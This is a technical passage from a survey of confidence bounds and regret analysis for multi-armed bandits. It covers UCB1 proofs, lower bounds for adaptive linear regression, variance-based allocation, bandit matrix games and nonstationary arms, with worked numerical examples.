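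Kaufmann and Koolen's bound has the best growth rate, but the product of normal mixtures remains narrower up to roughly 600 million pulls per arm in this example. Kaufmann and Koolen also report that their thresholds are smaller than that of Magureanu and colleagues when there are several arms. This holds here for normal rewards, where their threshold is about 61, compared with 103 for the older bound. For 0/1 rewards, their one-sided threshold is 116, so the older bound is tighter. The formulas they print for this comparison include the ln ln term once instead of once per arm, and omit a ln K from the older bound.

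*Dealing with Unknown Variances in Best-Arm Identification* (2022) applies the same idea to families of distributions with more than one unknown parameter. For any group of arms, it uses one likelihood-ratio martingale for all their observations, so ln(1/δ) again appears only once.

**The smallest mean.** Combining evidence across arms can reduce the upper limit for the smallest of K means. The smallest mean can be high only if all the means are high, so every arm with a low sample mean is evidence for reducing the upper limit. The lower limit gains nothing from joint evidence, because one low mean is enough to make the smallest mean low. Kaufmann and Koolen simulated this with up to ten arms of mean 0.1, four arms with higher means and δ = 10⁻¹⁰. As the number of arms sharing the lowest mean increased, the joint method gave a smaller upper limit than separate intervals.

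### When a dimension factor is unavoidable

In the product of normal mixtures, each arm adds ½ ln(1 + N_i/ρ) to the bound. For a single arm's mean, the analyst can avoid this by going back to armwise intervals, but in linear regression that is sometimes impossible.

In a linear bandit, the rule chooses a vector x of known features in each round, and the expected reward is the inner product of x with an unknown coefficient vector θ. Separate arms are the special case in which x has a single 1 and zeros elsewhere. The analyst wants to estimate one combination of the coefficients, written ⟨v, θ⟩. The design matrix D is the sum of xxᵀ over all rounds, plus λ times the identity matrix. If the design is fixed in advance, λ is zero and the noise is standard normal, the half-width is

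√(vᵀD⁻¹v) · √(2 ln(2/δ)).

For features that depend on the data, the standard bound is from Abbasi-Yadkori, Pál and Szepesvári (2011). It adds the logarithm of det(D)/det(λI) under the second square root. It also adds a smaller term to account for the use of λ. For K separate arms, the logarithm is Σ ln(1 + N_i/λ), which also appears in the product of normal mixtures with ρ = λ.

Lattimore (2023), in *A Lower Bound for Linear and Kernel Regression with Adaptive Covariates*, proves that this bound cannot be improved in general. The proof works in continuous time, where the smallest possible error has an exact formula. It takes any fixed sequence of feature vectors with d entries and adds an entry to each vector, which the rule chooses adaptively.

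The case d = 1 shows how the construction works. Suppose the fixed feature is always 1. With probability ½, both coefficients are zero. Otherwise, the adaptive feature's coefficient is 1 and the fixed feature's coefficient is an unknown φ, drawn from a normal distribution. The analyst only has to find out whether the adaptive feature's coefficient is 0 or 1.

The rule prevents this. In each round it computes the current estimate of φ, assuming that the coefficients are not zero, and sets the adaptive feature to minus that estimate. The predicted reward is then zero, as it would be if both coefficients were zero. Lattimore shows that the probability that both coefficients are zero, given the data, remains ½, so the analyst can do no better than guess ½ for a coefficient that is either 0 or 1.

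The design matrix does not reveal the problem, because the adaptive feature varies enough to suggest a much more accurate estimate. Dividing the expected squared error by vᵀD⁻¹v measures the discrepancy. Under a fixed design, least squares gives exactly 1. In the construction with λ = 1, n units of time and d fixed features used equally often, the smallest possible value for any estimator is

¼ · ( 1 + d ln(1 + n/d) − d + d²/(d + n) ),

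which grows like d ln(n/d). For d = 10 and n = 10,000 it is about 15, so the typical error is nearly four times what the fixed-design formula suggests.

Lattimore simulated the discrete version with d = 1, both coefficients equal to zero and 100,000 observations. Across 1,000 runs, the estimates of the adaptive feature's coefficient clustered around 1 instead of 0. Lattimore expects the theory to carry over to discrete time but does not prove it. Khamaru, Deshpande and colleagues (2021), in *Near-optimal inference in adaptive linear regression*, had already proved a weaker result for discrete observations. With two or more coefficients, but not with one, the worst-case squared error must exceed its fixed-design value by a factor of order ln n.

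The construction requires features that mix coefficients, so that the rule can use one coefficient to hide another. This can't happen with separate arms, because pulling arm 2 doesn't change what arm 1's rewards reveal about μ_1. An interval for one preselected arm therefore needs only the ln ln term for covering every count, however many other arms there are. But a joint bound on the sum of squared standardised errors over K arms must grow like K ln ln T, because a rule can sample each arm in turn until its error reaches its iterated-logarithm limit.

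Lattimore's theorem also exposed an error in the proofs of two earlier papers, one by Lattimore and Szepesvári, that had claimed bounds with an iterated-logarithm rate for linear regression. Both proofs assumed that if every entry of a vector x is no larger in absolute value than the corresponding entry of y, then xᵀVx ≤ yᵀVy for a positive-definite matrix V. This is true if V is diagonal, as it is for separate arms, but not in general. For example, if V is the 2×2 matrix with 1 on the diagonal and −0.9 elsewhere, then x = (1, 0) and y = (1, 1) give xᵀVx = 1 and yᵀVy = 0.2.

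For linear bandits, the lower bound means no confidence interval valid for every rule can be as narrow as the fixed-design one. Some algorithms achieve lower regret bounds by adding steps that make parts of the data independent, though Lattimore notes that these algorithms usually perform worse in practice. A sharper analysis of a simpler algorithm would have to use how that algorithm chooses its features.

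### The combined cost of selection and stopping

For separate intervals, the methods so far have added a ln K term for the choice of arm and a ln ln T term for the choice of time. Shihab and Habib prove that both terms are necessary and that they add together. Their model has M independent normal coordinates with variance 1, and the analyst observes all M in every round, whereas a bandit reveals only one arm. The analyst must give intervals, centred on the sample means, that hold for all coordinates at all times up to T.

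They compare the width with that of an interval for one coordinate at one time, both named in advance. Let α be the permitted error probability and let R be the largest value of √t times the half-width, over all coordinates, times and possible data. The smallest achievable R² is then between two constant multiples of

ln M + ln ln T,

apart from additive constants, where the multiples depend only on α. The upper bound comes from dividing α among coordinates and blocks of time that grow by a factor of 4.

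For the lower bound, set all the means to zero and let S_t be a coordinate's sum after t rounds.

1. If all the intervals hold, then |S_t| ≤ R√t for every coordinate and every t ≤ T.
2. Look only at t = 1, 4, 16, 64 and so on. Between 4^(k−1) and 4^k, the sum changes by an amount with variance ¾ · 4^k. These changes come from separate blocks of data, so they are independent.
3. By step 1, each change is at most R · 2^k + R · 2^(k−1) = 1.5 · R · 2^k in absolute value. Dividing by its standard deviation, (√3/2) · 2^k, gives a standard normal variable that is at most √3 · R in absolute value.
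4. There are J = ⌊log₄ T⌋ blocks, so M · J independent standard normal variables must all stay within √3 · R with probability at least 1 − α. Their largest absolute value is typically about √(2 ln(MJ)), so R² must be at least of order ln(MJ) = ln M + ln J.

J is proportional to ln T, which gives the ln ln T term. The two terms add because each of the M coordinates has J independent chances of a large deviation, and ln(M · J) = ln M + ln J.

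The proof uses the intervals only at times that grow by a factor of 4, so looking at them only at such times can improve the constants but not the rate. Shihab and Habib also prove the lower bound for quantiles of the width a procedure produces, so a procedure cannot give narrow intervals in most runs and very wide ones in a few.

The proven lower and upper bounds on R² are far apart. For M = 64, T = 100,000 and α = 0.05, the block argument shows that R² must be at least 5.0, while the explicit upper bound is 102. The smallest adequate value in simulation was 19.6. Increasing M from 1 to 256 at T = 100 raised this value from 8.2 to 19.3, while increasing T from 100 to 100,000 with one coordinate raised it only to 10.7. Over a larger grid of up to 1,024 coordinates and about a million rounds, a formula that added a multiple of each logarithm explained 99.8% of the variation. Including an interaction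 term raised that figure by only 0.01 percentage points.

**Coverage experiments.** Shihab and Habib then simulated an analyst who always inspects the worst-looking coordinate at the worst time. The fixed-sample interval should hold 95% of the time. With one coordinate, it held in 60% of runs at the shortest horizon and 30% at the longest, about a million rounds. With ten or more coordinates, it held in at most 0.6% of runs. Intervals built from blocks of time held in at least 99.7% of runs, but they were 3.9 to 5.8 times as wide as the fixed-sample interval.

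That width is larger than validity requires. An ordinary union bound over all M · T pairs of coordinate and time had R² between 24 and 41, while the block construction had values between 87 and 116. The union bound has the worse growth rate, but it was narrower throughout these experiments. Normal mixtures did much worse on this measure, with values from 750 to 17,510, probably because R is the largest normalised width at any time and a mixture tuned for large samples is very wide after the first few observations.

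Coverage also depends on the normal model. With 100 coordinates, it fell to 88% when the data were errors coded as 0 or 1, with error probability 0.1. In a related test with ten coordinates, averaging the data in batches before computing the intervals largely fixed this problem. Intervals based on Hoeffding's lemma would not need batching.

In a further test, Shihab and Habib used the intervals to monitor an image classifier's error rate on each of ten classes over 20,000 steps. From step 10,000, they gradually added noise to the images. The fixed-sample intervals raised a false alarm before the noise began in all 200 runs, typically after about 320 steps. The block intervals raised no false alarms and detected the deterioration in all 200 runs. The median delay was 7,156 steps, or about 716 images of the class that triggered the alarm.

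By the inclusion argument, the upper bound carries over from this model to bandits. The lower bound carries over only to guarantees that must hold for every allocation rule. One such rule pulls the arms in rotation, and after M · T rounds it has produced the same data as T rounds of Shihab and Habib's model. The width of intervals for normal rewards that remain valid under this rule and any later selection must therefore include both logarithms. The theorem gives no lower bound for a particular algorithm such as UCB, because that algorithm may never produce the counts at which a narrower interval would fail.

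## From accurate estimates to a guarantee on performance

Confidence intervals that all contain their true means do not by themselves limit the reward that an algorithm loses. A regret bound also has to use the rule by which the algorithm picks arms. Slivkins does this for two algorithms with the radius

r(n) = √(2 ln T / n).

A union bound over arms and counts shows that all intervals of this width contain their arms' true means simultaneously with probability at least 1 − 2K/T³. The rest of the argument assumes that they do and uses only algebra.

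### An arm still in play has a small gap

Successive elimination pulls every remaining arm once per phase, then drops each arm whose upper limit is below another arm's lower limit. On the good event it never drops the best arm, whose upper limit is at least its true mean, while no arm's lower limit exceeds that mean. Suppose arm i is still in play after n pulls of each arm. Its interval overlaps the best arm's, so

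μ_i + 2r(n) ≥ upper limit of i ≥ lower limit of the best arm ≥ μ_best − 2r(n).

The gap Δ_i is therefore at most 4r(n). Solving for n shows that arm i gets at most 32 ln T/Δ_i² + 1 pulls.

UCB1, which Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and Fischer (2002) introduced in *Finite-time Analysis of the Multiarmed Bandit Problem*, plays the arm with the largest upper limit. If it picks arm i when that arm has had n pulls, then

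μ_i + 2r(n) ≥ upper limit of i ≥ upper limit of the best arm ≥ μ_best.

Under UCB1, the gap is at most 2r(n), so arm i gets at most 8 ln T/Δ_i² + 1 pulls. The bound does not involve the best arm's radius, so the argument works even if the algorithm has hardly sampled that arm. For T = 10,000 and a gap of 0.2, the limits are about 1,840 pulls under UCB1 and 7,370 under successive elimination.

Typical counts are about a quarter of these limits, because the proofs allow the sample means to be off by a full radius. If every sample mean equalled its true mean, successive elimination would drop arm i once 2r(n) fell below the gap, after about 8 ln T/Δ_i² pulls. UCB1 would mostly stop pulling it once r(n) fell below the gap, after about 2 ln T/Δ_i². *UCB algorithms for multi-armed bandits* (2024) makes this kind of estimate rigorous. It shows that UCB's counts stay close to the values given by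 a deterministic formula, and it derives the precise regret from them.

### Two ways to add up the loss

In a single run the loss is the sum of Δ_i · N_i(T) over the arms. Inserting UCB1's limit on each count gives the gap-dependent bound

Σ (8 ln T/Δ_i + Δ_i), summed over arms with a positive gap.

For the clinic's gaps of 0.1 and 0.2, the leading term is 120 ln T. With 10,000 patients it is 1,105, more than the 1,000 that simple rotation loses. With a million patients it is 1,658, while rotation loses 100,000.

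This bound tends to infinity as a gap shrinks to zero, although an arm with a tiny gap costs almost nothing. A gap-free bound avoids the problem by using the limit on the gap instead of the limit on the count. Ignoring one pull per arm, Δ_i ≤ 2√(2 ln T/N_i), so

total loss ≤ √(8 ln T) · (√N_1 + … + √N_K).

The allocation rule determines the counts, but they must add up to T. The square root is concave, meaning that each further pull adds less to √N_i than the one before. Moving a pull from a heavily sampled arm to a lightly sampled one therefore increases the sum, and the sum is largest when every arm has T/K pulls. The loss is then at most

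√(8KT ln T).

For K = 10 and T = 10,000, this bound is about 2,714. If one arm takes every pull, the bound falls to about 858, because an arm with 10,000 pulls can have a gap of at most 0.086, while ten arms with 1,000 pulls each can have gaps of up to 0.271. The best arm adds no regret, so leaving it out of the sum lowers the worst case to 2,575.

Slivkins points out that both bounds hold for any algorithm whose gaps are at most a constant times the radius. For successive elimination the constant is twice as large, and the gap-free bound becomes 5,429. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* gives another version of the UCB argument, which bounds the loss in each round by the width of the chosen arm's interval and then adds up the widths. Since 1 + 1/√2 + … + 1/√n is at most 2√n, the resulting bound is also twice as large here, but the argument works even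 if an arm's gap changes between rounds.

Kalvit and Zeevi (2021) prove in *A Closer Look at the Worst-case Behavior of Multi-armed Bandit Algorithms* that UCB splits its pulls almost equally between two nearly equal arms. In their 20,000 simulations of 10,000 pulls each with two identical arms, the first arm's share of the pulls clustered around one half under UCB1, but ranged from almost zero to almost one under Thompson sampling. They also prove that UCB's worst-case regret grows like √(T ln T), so no sharper analysis of the same algorithm could remove the logarithm.

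### Runs in which an interval fails

Expected regret includes the runs outside the good event. Such a run has regret at most T, and the probability of falling outside the good event is at most 2K/T³, so these runs add at most 2K/T² to the expected regret. In the example with ten arms, this bound is 0.0000002.

The radius is therefore wider than it needs to be. If the good event fails with probability δ, the failures add at most δT to the expected regret, and setting δ = 1/T keeps this to at most 1. Dividing δ equally among the KT pairs of an arm and a sample count gives the radius √(ln(2KT²)/(2n)). In the example, this radius is 24% narrower and lowers the gap-free bound from 2,714 to about 2,070.

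A fixed δ such as 0.05 is too large to give a useful bound on expected regret. Failures could contribute as much as 500 to the expected regret over 10,000 rounds, and this contribution grows in proportion to T. The regret bound would still hold with probability 95%, but that is a high-probability guarantee rather than a bound on expected regret.

A constant failure probability can cause linear regret, as it does for the greedy rule, which in effect uses a radius of zero. The lecture notes *Multi-armed Bandits* (Ganesh, 2019) consider arms that give rewards of 0 or 1. If the best arm gives 0 on its first pull and the second-best gives 1, the greedy rule never pulls the best arm again. With means of 0.6 and 0.5, this happens with probability 0.2, and each later round then adds 0.1 to the regret. These runs alone contribute about 200 to the expected regret over 10,000 rounds, and their contribution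 doubles when the horizon doubles.

### The original proof of UCB1

Auer and colleagues did not use a good event. Their radius is √(2 ln t/n), with the current round t in place of the horizon, so the algorithm does not need to know T. They prove that the expected regret is at most

8 · Σ ln T/Δ_i + (1 + π²/3) · Σ Δ_i,

where both sums run over the arms with a positive gap. The proof bounds the expected count of one inferior arm i at a time:

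1. Let ℓ be 8 ln T/Δ_i², rounded up. The final count N_i(T) is at most ℓ plus the number of rounds in which UCB1 picks arm i although it already has at least ℓ pulls.
2. In such a round t, arm i's upper limit is at least the best arm's. Their counts are random, so replace this event by the union over every possible pair of counts, s for the best arm and s_i ≥ ℓ for arm i.
3. For a given pair, the event requires one of three things. The best arm's mean over its first s tape entries is at least a radius too low, or arm i's mean over its first s_i entries is at least a radius too high, or the gap is less than two of arm i's radii. The choice of ℓ rules out the last.
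4. By Hoeffding's inequality at fixed counts, each of the other two has probability at most t⁻⁴.
5. There are at most t² pairs in round t, so the expected number of these extra pulls is at most the sum of 2t² · t⁻⁴ = 2/t² over all t, which is π²/3.

The expected count is therefore at most 8 ln T/Δ_i² + 1 + π²/3. Multiplying this bound by the gap Δ_i and summing over the arms gives the theorem.

Each inferior arm's bound involves only two tapes, so the K intervals never all have to hold at once, and K does not appear inside the logarithm. Auer and colleagues note that the rewards of different arms may be dependent, and that each of an arm's rewards need only have the same mean given that arm's earlier rewards.

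Since Δ_i² · E[N_i(T)] is at most 8 ln T + 4.3, the same concavity argument shows that the expected regret is at most √((8 ln T + 4.3) · KT), or 2,792 in the example. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* also derives its worst-case bound from a bound on expected counts.

The drawback of Auer and colleagues' method is that it bounds only the average loss over runs. A proof based on a good event also shows that a large loss is improbable, and the same event can support further claims about the same run. Such a proof adds ln K to the logarithm in the radius, which is usually a small increase. With the radius √(ln(2KT²)/(2n)), ten arms and T = 10,000, K contributes 2.3 of the 21.4 in the logarithm.

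### Where the constants come from

Each failure in step 3 concerns only one of the two counts, so the failure probabilities need not be summed over pairs of counts. Summing them over t counts for each arm instead of t² pairs permits a smaller radius. *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) uses √(3 ln t/(2n)), for which the failure probability at a fixed count is t⁻³. This lowers the threshold from 8 ln T/Δ_i² to 6 ln T/Δ_i², and the failure probabilities still add up to π²/3.

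Ganesh goes further, using the radius √(α ln t/(2n)) for any α > 1 and obtaining a leading regret term of 2α ln T/Δ_i. The proof treats the random count N_i(t) as fixed when it applies Hoeffding's inequality, and so bounds the failure probability by t^(−α). The inclusion argument gives only the weaker bound t · t^(−α). The sum of these terms over t is finite when α is above 2, but not at α = 2, the value the notes recommend.

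Peeling repairs the proof. Garivier and Cappé's theorem for a random count bounds the failure probability at round t by e · ⌈α(ln t)²⌉ · t^(−α), and this bound has a finite sum over t for every α > 1. Ganesh's leading term is therefore correct, and only the additive constant has to increase.

Lai and Robbins proved in 1985 that any rule with low regret on every problem must eventually pull an inferior arm at least about ln T/d(μ_i, μ_best) times, where d is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. For 0/1 rewards with means near 1/2, that is about ln T/(2Δ_i²), a sixteenth of the upper bound for UCB1. UCB1's radius is twice as wide as peeling requires, which accounts for a factor of four. The other factor of four comes from the analysis, which assumes that arm i's sample mean could be a full radius too high in every round.

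Auer and colleagues also give a second algorithm, UCB2, which plays its chosen arm for blocks of growing length. The leading constant in its bound can be arbitrarily close to 1/2, but the additive constant grows without limit as the leading constant approaches 1/2. For normal rewards, *On Lai's Upper Confidence Bound in Multi-Armed Bandits* (2024) proves a finite-time bound with the optimal leading constant.

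The gap-free bound is also loose. Slivkins proves that every algorithm has regret of at least a constant times √(KT) on some problem, so √(8KT ln T) is too large by a factor of order √(ln T). Lattimore (2016), in *Regret Analysis of the Anytime Optimally Confident UCB Algorithm*, explains how a smaller radius can remove most of this factor. Suppose a failure with probability δ makes the algorithm play an arm with gap Δ for the rest of the experiment. This adds δΔT to the expected regret. Learning that the arm is inferior already adds about 1/Δ, so δ can be as large as about 1/(TΔ²) without changing the order of the regret. When the gap is small, this is much larger than 1/T.

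The algorithm doesn't know an arm's gap, but it can roughly estimate it from the number of times it has pulled the arm, since UCB pulls an arm roughly 1/Δ² times, up to logarithms. The radius can therefore use ln(t/N_i) in place of ln t. Lattimore shows that the regret is then at most a constant times Σ (Δ_i + ln(TΔ_i²)/Δ_i), which implies a worst-case regret of order √(KT ln K). A more elaborate radius comes within a factor of √(ln ln T) of the best possible rate without knowing the horizon. Algorithms that know the horizon can achieve the best rate up to a constant.

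### Estimating every mean well

UCB1 mostly stops pulling an inferior arm once the confidence radius is about equal to the gap, so it learns little more than that the arm is inferior. This makes it a poor choice for a company that polls customers about several products and wants an accurate mean for each.

*Upper-Confidence-Bound Algorithms for Active Learning in Multi-Armed Bandits* (Carpentier, Lazaric and colleagues, 2011) measures success by the largest expected squared error among the K arms. With fixed counts, arm i's expected squared error is σ_i²/n_i, where σ_i² is its variance and n_i is its number of samples. The largest error is minimized when all K errors are equal, which requires counts proportional to the variances. Each error is then V/T, where V is the sum of the variances and T is the total number of samples.

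The variances are unknown, so their algorithm CH-AS (Chernoff–Hoeffding allocation strategy) uses upper limits for them. It pulls each arm twice and from then on pulls the arm with the largest value of

( s_i² + 5√(ln(1/δ)/(2N_i)) ) / N_i,

where s_i² is the arm's sample variance. The numerator is an upper limit for the variance, so the whole expression is an optimistic guess at how much error remains.

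The proof resembles the one for UCB1. Hoeffding's inequality, applied to the averages of the rewards and of their squares, shows that all these limits hold at every count with probability at least 1 − 4TKδ. Suppose these limits hold and one arm ends up with fewer pulls than its target. Then some other arm must have more than its target. When CH-AS last pulled that other arm, its index was the largest, but it was already close to V/T. The first arm's index was no larger, so its count cannot be far below its target. All the counts are therefore within order √(T ln(1/δ)) of their targets.

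Accurate counts do not immediately imply accurate means, because the formula σ_i²/n_i fails when the count depends on the rewards. Carpentier and colleagues use an identity due to Wald, by which the expected square of an arm's centred sum is σ_i² · E[N_i]. Dividing by the square of a lower limit for the count gives nearly σ_i²/n_i, provided that the count varies little. With δ = T^(−5/2), the largest squared error exceeds V/T by at most

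28K√(ln T) / (T^(3/2) · V · λ^(5/2)),

plus a term of order ln T/T², where λ is the smallest target share of the pulls.

This guarantee matters only for very long experiments. With two fair coins, the most favourable case for two arms, the excess falls below V/T only after about 27 million rounds. The allowance in the index is also large. For T = 10,000, it exceeds 1/4, the largest variance a reward in [0,1] can have, until an arm has been pulled about 4,600 times. With three or more arms, CH-AS will therefore spread 10,000 pulls fairly evenly whatever the variances are.

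CH-AS shows the same weakness on an arm whose reward never varies. It pulls the arm about T^(2/3) times, although one pull is enough to learn the mean. A second algorithm, B-AS, replaces Hoeffding's inequality with an empirical Bernstein inequality and keeps the counts near their targets even when one variance is tiny. The bound on its squared error still gets worse as λ shrinks, except for normal rewards, whose sample mean and sample variance are independent. When successes are rare, the two are strongly dependent because a run of early failures makes both estimates too low. The algorithm then pulls the arm too little just when its estimate of the mean is poor.

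### When adaptive allocation beats equal allocation

Lin, Ham and Bojinov (2026), in *Benefits and Costs of Adaptive Sampling*, minimise the sum of the squared errors instead of the largest one. The best fixed counts are then proportional to the standard deviations, a rule known as Neyman allocation. Suppose a clinic's three treatments succeed with probabilities 0.5, 0.1 and 0.02, and it has 300 patients:

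| Allocation | Patients per treatment | Largest squared error | Sum of squared errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 100, 100, 100 | 0.0025 | 0.0036 |
| Proportional to variance | 209, 75, 16 | 0.0012 | 0.0036 |
| Proportional to standard deviation | 160, 96, 44 | 0.0016 | 0.0029 |

Allocation by variance halves the largest error but, apart from rounding, leaves the sum of the errors unchanged, so the choice of target matters. It also matters for identifying the best arm. *Multi-Metric Adaptive Experimental Design Under a Fixed Budget with Validation* (2025) shows that Neyman allocation can have an arbitrarily larger error probability in this task than allocation by variance. With two normal arms, however, allocation by variance is within a factor of two of optimal.

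Lin and colleagues ask whether the gain remains when the standard deviations are unknown. Their design starts with a pilot that divides N_1 pulls equally among the arms. It then assigns each later pull at random, with probabilities p_i that may depend on past data. They estimate each arm's mean by adding a correction to its pilot average. The correction weights each later observation's deviation from that average by 1/p_i. This estimator is unbiased, and its squared error has an exact formula.

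Let S be the sum of the standard deviations. The adaptive design has a total squared error no larger than that of equal allocation exactly when the sum of two terms, averaged over the later rounds, is at most KV − S². The first term is the expected value of Σ (σ_i − S·p_i)²/p_i, which is zero under perfect Neyman allocation. The second is the expected value of Σ (error of pilot mean i)² · (1/p_i − 1), which is the error added by relying on an imperfect pilot average. If all the arms have the same standard deviation, KV − S² is zero and adaptive allocation cannot improve on equal allocation.

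For normal rewards and a single update after the pilot, the condition gives the minimum pilot size:

| Standard deviations | Smallest sufficient pilot | Largest possible reduction in total squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1, 5 | 12 | 43% |
| 1, 1, 2, 2, 3, 3, 4, 4, 5, 5 | 80 | 18% |
| 3, 3, 3, 4 | 260 | 1.7% |

In simulations of the first case with 500 pulls, a pilot of 28 reduced the total squared error by 32%. A pilot of 8 more than doubled it, but the exact expected error is infinite, because with two pilot observations per arm a sample standard deviation can be extremely close to zero. At a pilot of 12, the simulated reduction was 12%, but the exact formula gives 7.5%, because 2,000 runs are too few to represent the rare, very large errors.

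These pilot sizes are too small when successes are rare. For the clinic's three treatments, the formula for normal rewards would give only 18 pilot patients, six per treatment. The treatment that succeeds 2% of the time would then have an 89% chance of no successes in the pilot. In that case, its sample standard deviation would be zero, and the clinic would never use that treatment again. A practical version needs a minimum probability of selecting each arm, or a much longer pilot.

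Accurate estimates also conflict with low regret. If every inferior arm gets n pulls, the typical error of its mean is of order 1/√n and the average regret per round is of order n/T. Both are of order T^(−1/3) when n is about T^(2/3), which makes total regret of order T^(2/3), the same rate as a plan that explores first and then commits. UCB pulls each inferior arm only about ln T times.

Lin and colleagues prove that three adaptive policies achieve this rate for a weighted sum of the estimation errors and the average regret. The simplest explores at random with a probability that shrinks like t^(−1/3), and otherwise follows an ordinary bandit algorithm. With eight arms and 1,000 rounds, its combined loss was 1.78, about the same as the 1.77 for equal allocation. A policy that repeatedly recomputes the best allocation from its current estimates had a loss of 1.45, close to the 1.38 for the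 best fixed allocation chosen with all means and variances known.

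## When an opponent or a changing environment affects the samples

In a game, the opponent's moves and the learner's allocation rule together determine what the learner observes. If each source of rewards still produces independent draws from one distribution, a bound that holds for every allocation rule applies unchanged, because the opponent's behaviour can be treated as part of the rule. If an arm's reward distribution changes, the n-th entry on its reward tape no longer has a fixed distribution, and the proof needs a different tape or a different tail bound.

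### Games with noisy payoffs

A defender chooses which of two servers to monitor, and an attacker chooses which one to attack. Monitoring server 1 detects an attack on server 1 with probability 0.9 and an attack on server 2 with probability 0.1. If the defender estimates a single detection rate for monitoring server 1, the mean of the samples falls from 0.9 to 0.1 when the attacker switches from server 1 to server 2. The defender can avoid this by estimating a separate rate for each pair of defender and attacker actions, since all four means stay fixed.

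*Matrix games with bandit feedback* (O'Donoghue, Lattimore and Osband, 2020) studies such games in general. The learner and an opponent choose actions simultaneously. Each pair of actions has an unknown mean payoff in [0,1], and both players see the two actions and a noisy payoff. The game is zero-sum, so the opponent loses what the learner gains. Let K be the number of pairs. Each pair has its own tape, and the number of times it is played depends on both players. The opponent may know the true means and react to the whole history, but must choose before the round's noise is drawn.

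Regret here is the shortfall from the value of the game, V, which is the highest expected payoff that the learner could guarantee with known means by randomising over actions. The algorithm is a version of UCB. It adds the radius √(2 ln(2KT²)/n) to the sample mean of each pair with n observations, treats these upper limits as the true payoffs, and plays the randomised strategy with the best guaranteed payoff. The noise has sub-Gaussian scale 1, so the radius is twice what rewards in [0,1] would need. The regret bound follows in four steps:

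1. There are KT combinations of a pair and a count, and each interval has two sides. Each side fails with probability at most 1/(2KT²), so all the intervals hold with probability at least 1 − 1/T.
2. On this good event, every upper limit is at least the true mean, so the game defined by the upper limits has a value of at least V.
3. The learner's strategy guarantees that value in the optimistic game against any opponent, including the actual one. The expected loss in a round is therefore at most the expected overestimate for the pair played, which is at most two radii.
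4. The counts add up to T, so the sum of the radii is largest when all pairs have equal counts. Runs outside the good event add at most 1.

The regret is at most 4√2 · √(KT ln(2KT²)) + 1. An opponent can steer play towards a pair the learner knows little about, but each such round gives the learner another observation of that pair.

O'Donoghue and colleagues give the constant in their bound as 2, but it should be 4√2. Their proof counts one radius where it needs two to account for the error of the sample mean, and it underestimates the sum of the radii by a factor of √2. The correction doesn't change the growth rate, but it raises the bound from 1,812 to about 5,120 for a game with four pairs and 10,000 rounds.

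Valid intervals do not protect every algorithm against an opponent. O'Donoghue and colleagues show this for Thompson sampling with the following payoffs to the learner:

| | Learner plays 1 | Learner plays 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Opponent plays 1 | r | 0 |
| Opponent plays 2 | 0 | −1 |

The learner knows every payoff except r, which is 1 or −1 with equal probability. Suppose r is 1 and the opponent knows it. The opponent then always plays action 2, so the learner never observes r. In half of all rounds, Thompson sampling draws r = −1 and plays each action with probability ½. It therefore plays action 2 in a quarter of all rounds and loses 1 each time, for a total of about 2,500 over 10,000 rounds. In an ordinary bandit, no opponent can keep the learner from observing the payoff that would correct its mistake. UCB avoids this loss because its estimate of r is never too low on the good event.

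UCB can still adjust slowly. *On the Limitations and Possibilities of Nash Regret Minimization* (2023) proves that UCB's regret is at least of order √(T ln T) in a game with payoffs 2/3 and 1/3 on the diagonal and 0 elsewhere, even without noise. The paper's algorithms have regret of order (ln T)² on the same game.

### Sharing a reward with other players

Opponents can also affect a player's payoff without affecting the player's data. *Multi-Player Resource-Sharing Games with Fair Reward Allocation* (Wijewardena and Neely, 2024) analyses a game in which each player picks r of K resources, and everyone who picks a resource gets an equal share of its reward. The resources might be communication channels whose users share the data rate.

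Player 1 sees the full reward of each chosen resource before it is divided among the users. One tape per resource is therefore enough, however many others choose it. If player 1 saw only a share, the mean would depend on the number of users, and player 1 would have to know that number to recover the full reward.

Player 1 wants a good expected payoff against the worst choices the others could make. The algorithm keeps a probability of picking each resource. In every round it finds the opponents' choices that would lower the payoff most under the current upper limits, then shifts the probabilities to improve the payoff against those choices. It never uses the opponents' actual moves, so those moves do not affect even the counts.

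For an upper limit C on the mean rewards, Wijewardena and Neely prove a regret bound of order √(T ln T), in which the logarithm is ln(2KrC·T³(T+1)). Its factors come from separate steps of the proof:

| Step | Factor |
|---|---|
| Cover a random count with shares δ/(n(n+1)), then replace n by T | T(T+1) |
| Add the failure probabilities over all rounds | T |
| Add them over all resources and both tails | 2K |
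| Make δ small enough that failed runs, which lose up to rCT, add at most 1 | rCT |

The union bound over rounds is unnecessary because intervals that hold at every sample count also hold in every round. Splitting the failure probability equally over the T counts changes the logarithm to ln(2KrC·T²). For five resources, two picks per player, C = 1 and T = 10,000, this change reduces the logarithm from 39.8 to 21.4 and narrows the radius by 27%. With the original logarithm, the regret bound exceeds the largest possible loss, rCT, until about round 34,000.

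The proof also fills the unread entries of each tape with the true mean. This makes the entries dependent, but the lemma in the next step assumes independence. Filling the unread entries with fresh draws instead, as LeanBandits does, fixes the proof without changing the bound.

### Rewards that change during the run

Suppose a news item attracts 80% of readers for the first 100 rounds and 20% afterwards. Its 50th pull may come in round 50 or round 150, depending on the allocation rule, so the 50th entry on its tape has no fixed distribution.

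*Nonstationary Multi-Armed Bandits with Heterogeneous Arm Classes* (Levy, Touitou and Rosenberg, 2026) adapts the argument to arms whose means change from time to time. The environment must fix the whole sequence of means before play begins. Each arm's timeline then splits into stationary segments, within which its rewards are independent draws from one distribution, and each segment gets its own tape.

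Their algorithm must detect the changes, so it compares averages over many intervals of rounds. Such an interval can begin in the middle of a segment, and a bound on the first n entries would not cover it. The proof therefore bounds every consecutive block of entries:

1. A segment of d rounds has a tape with d entries, which contains d(d+1)/2 consecutive blocks. Over all arms and segments there are at most K·T(T+1)/2 blocks, and the proof uses the simpler limit KT².
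2. For a fixed block of n entries, Hoeffding's inequality with radius √(8 ln(2TK)/n) gives a failure probability of at most 2(2TK)⁻¹⁶. By the union bound, all blocks hold together with probability at least 1 − 1/T.
3. Take any interval of rounds within one segment, however the algorithm chose it. If the arm had h pulls in the segment before the interval and n during it, the observed rewards are entries h + 1 to h + n. Both h and n may depend on the rewards, but step 2 already covers that block.

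This is the inclusion argument applied to blocks instead of initial stretches of the tape. With ten arms and 10,000 rounds, the union bound covers about 500 million events instead of 100,000. At an error probability of 1/T, the two-sided radius at n = 100 rises from 0.327 to 0.387, so an arm needs 40% more observations for the same precision. If the means change, the union bound covers slightly fewer events, because no block crosses a boundary between segments.

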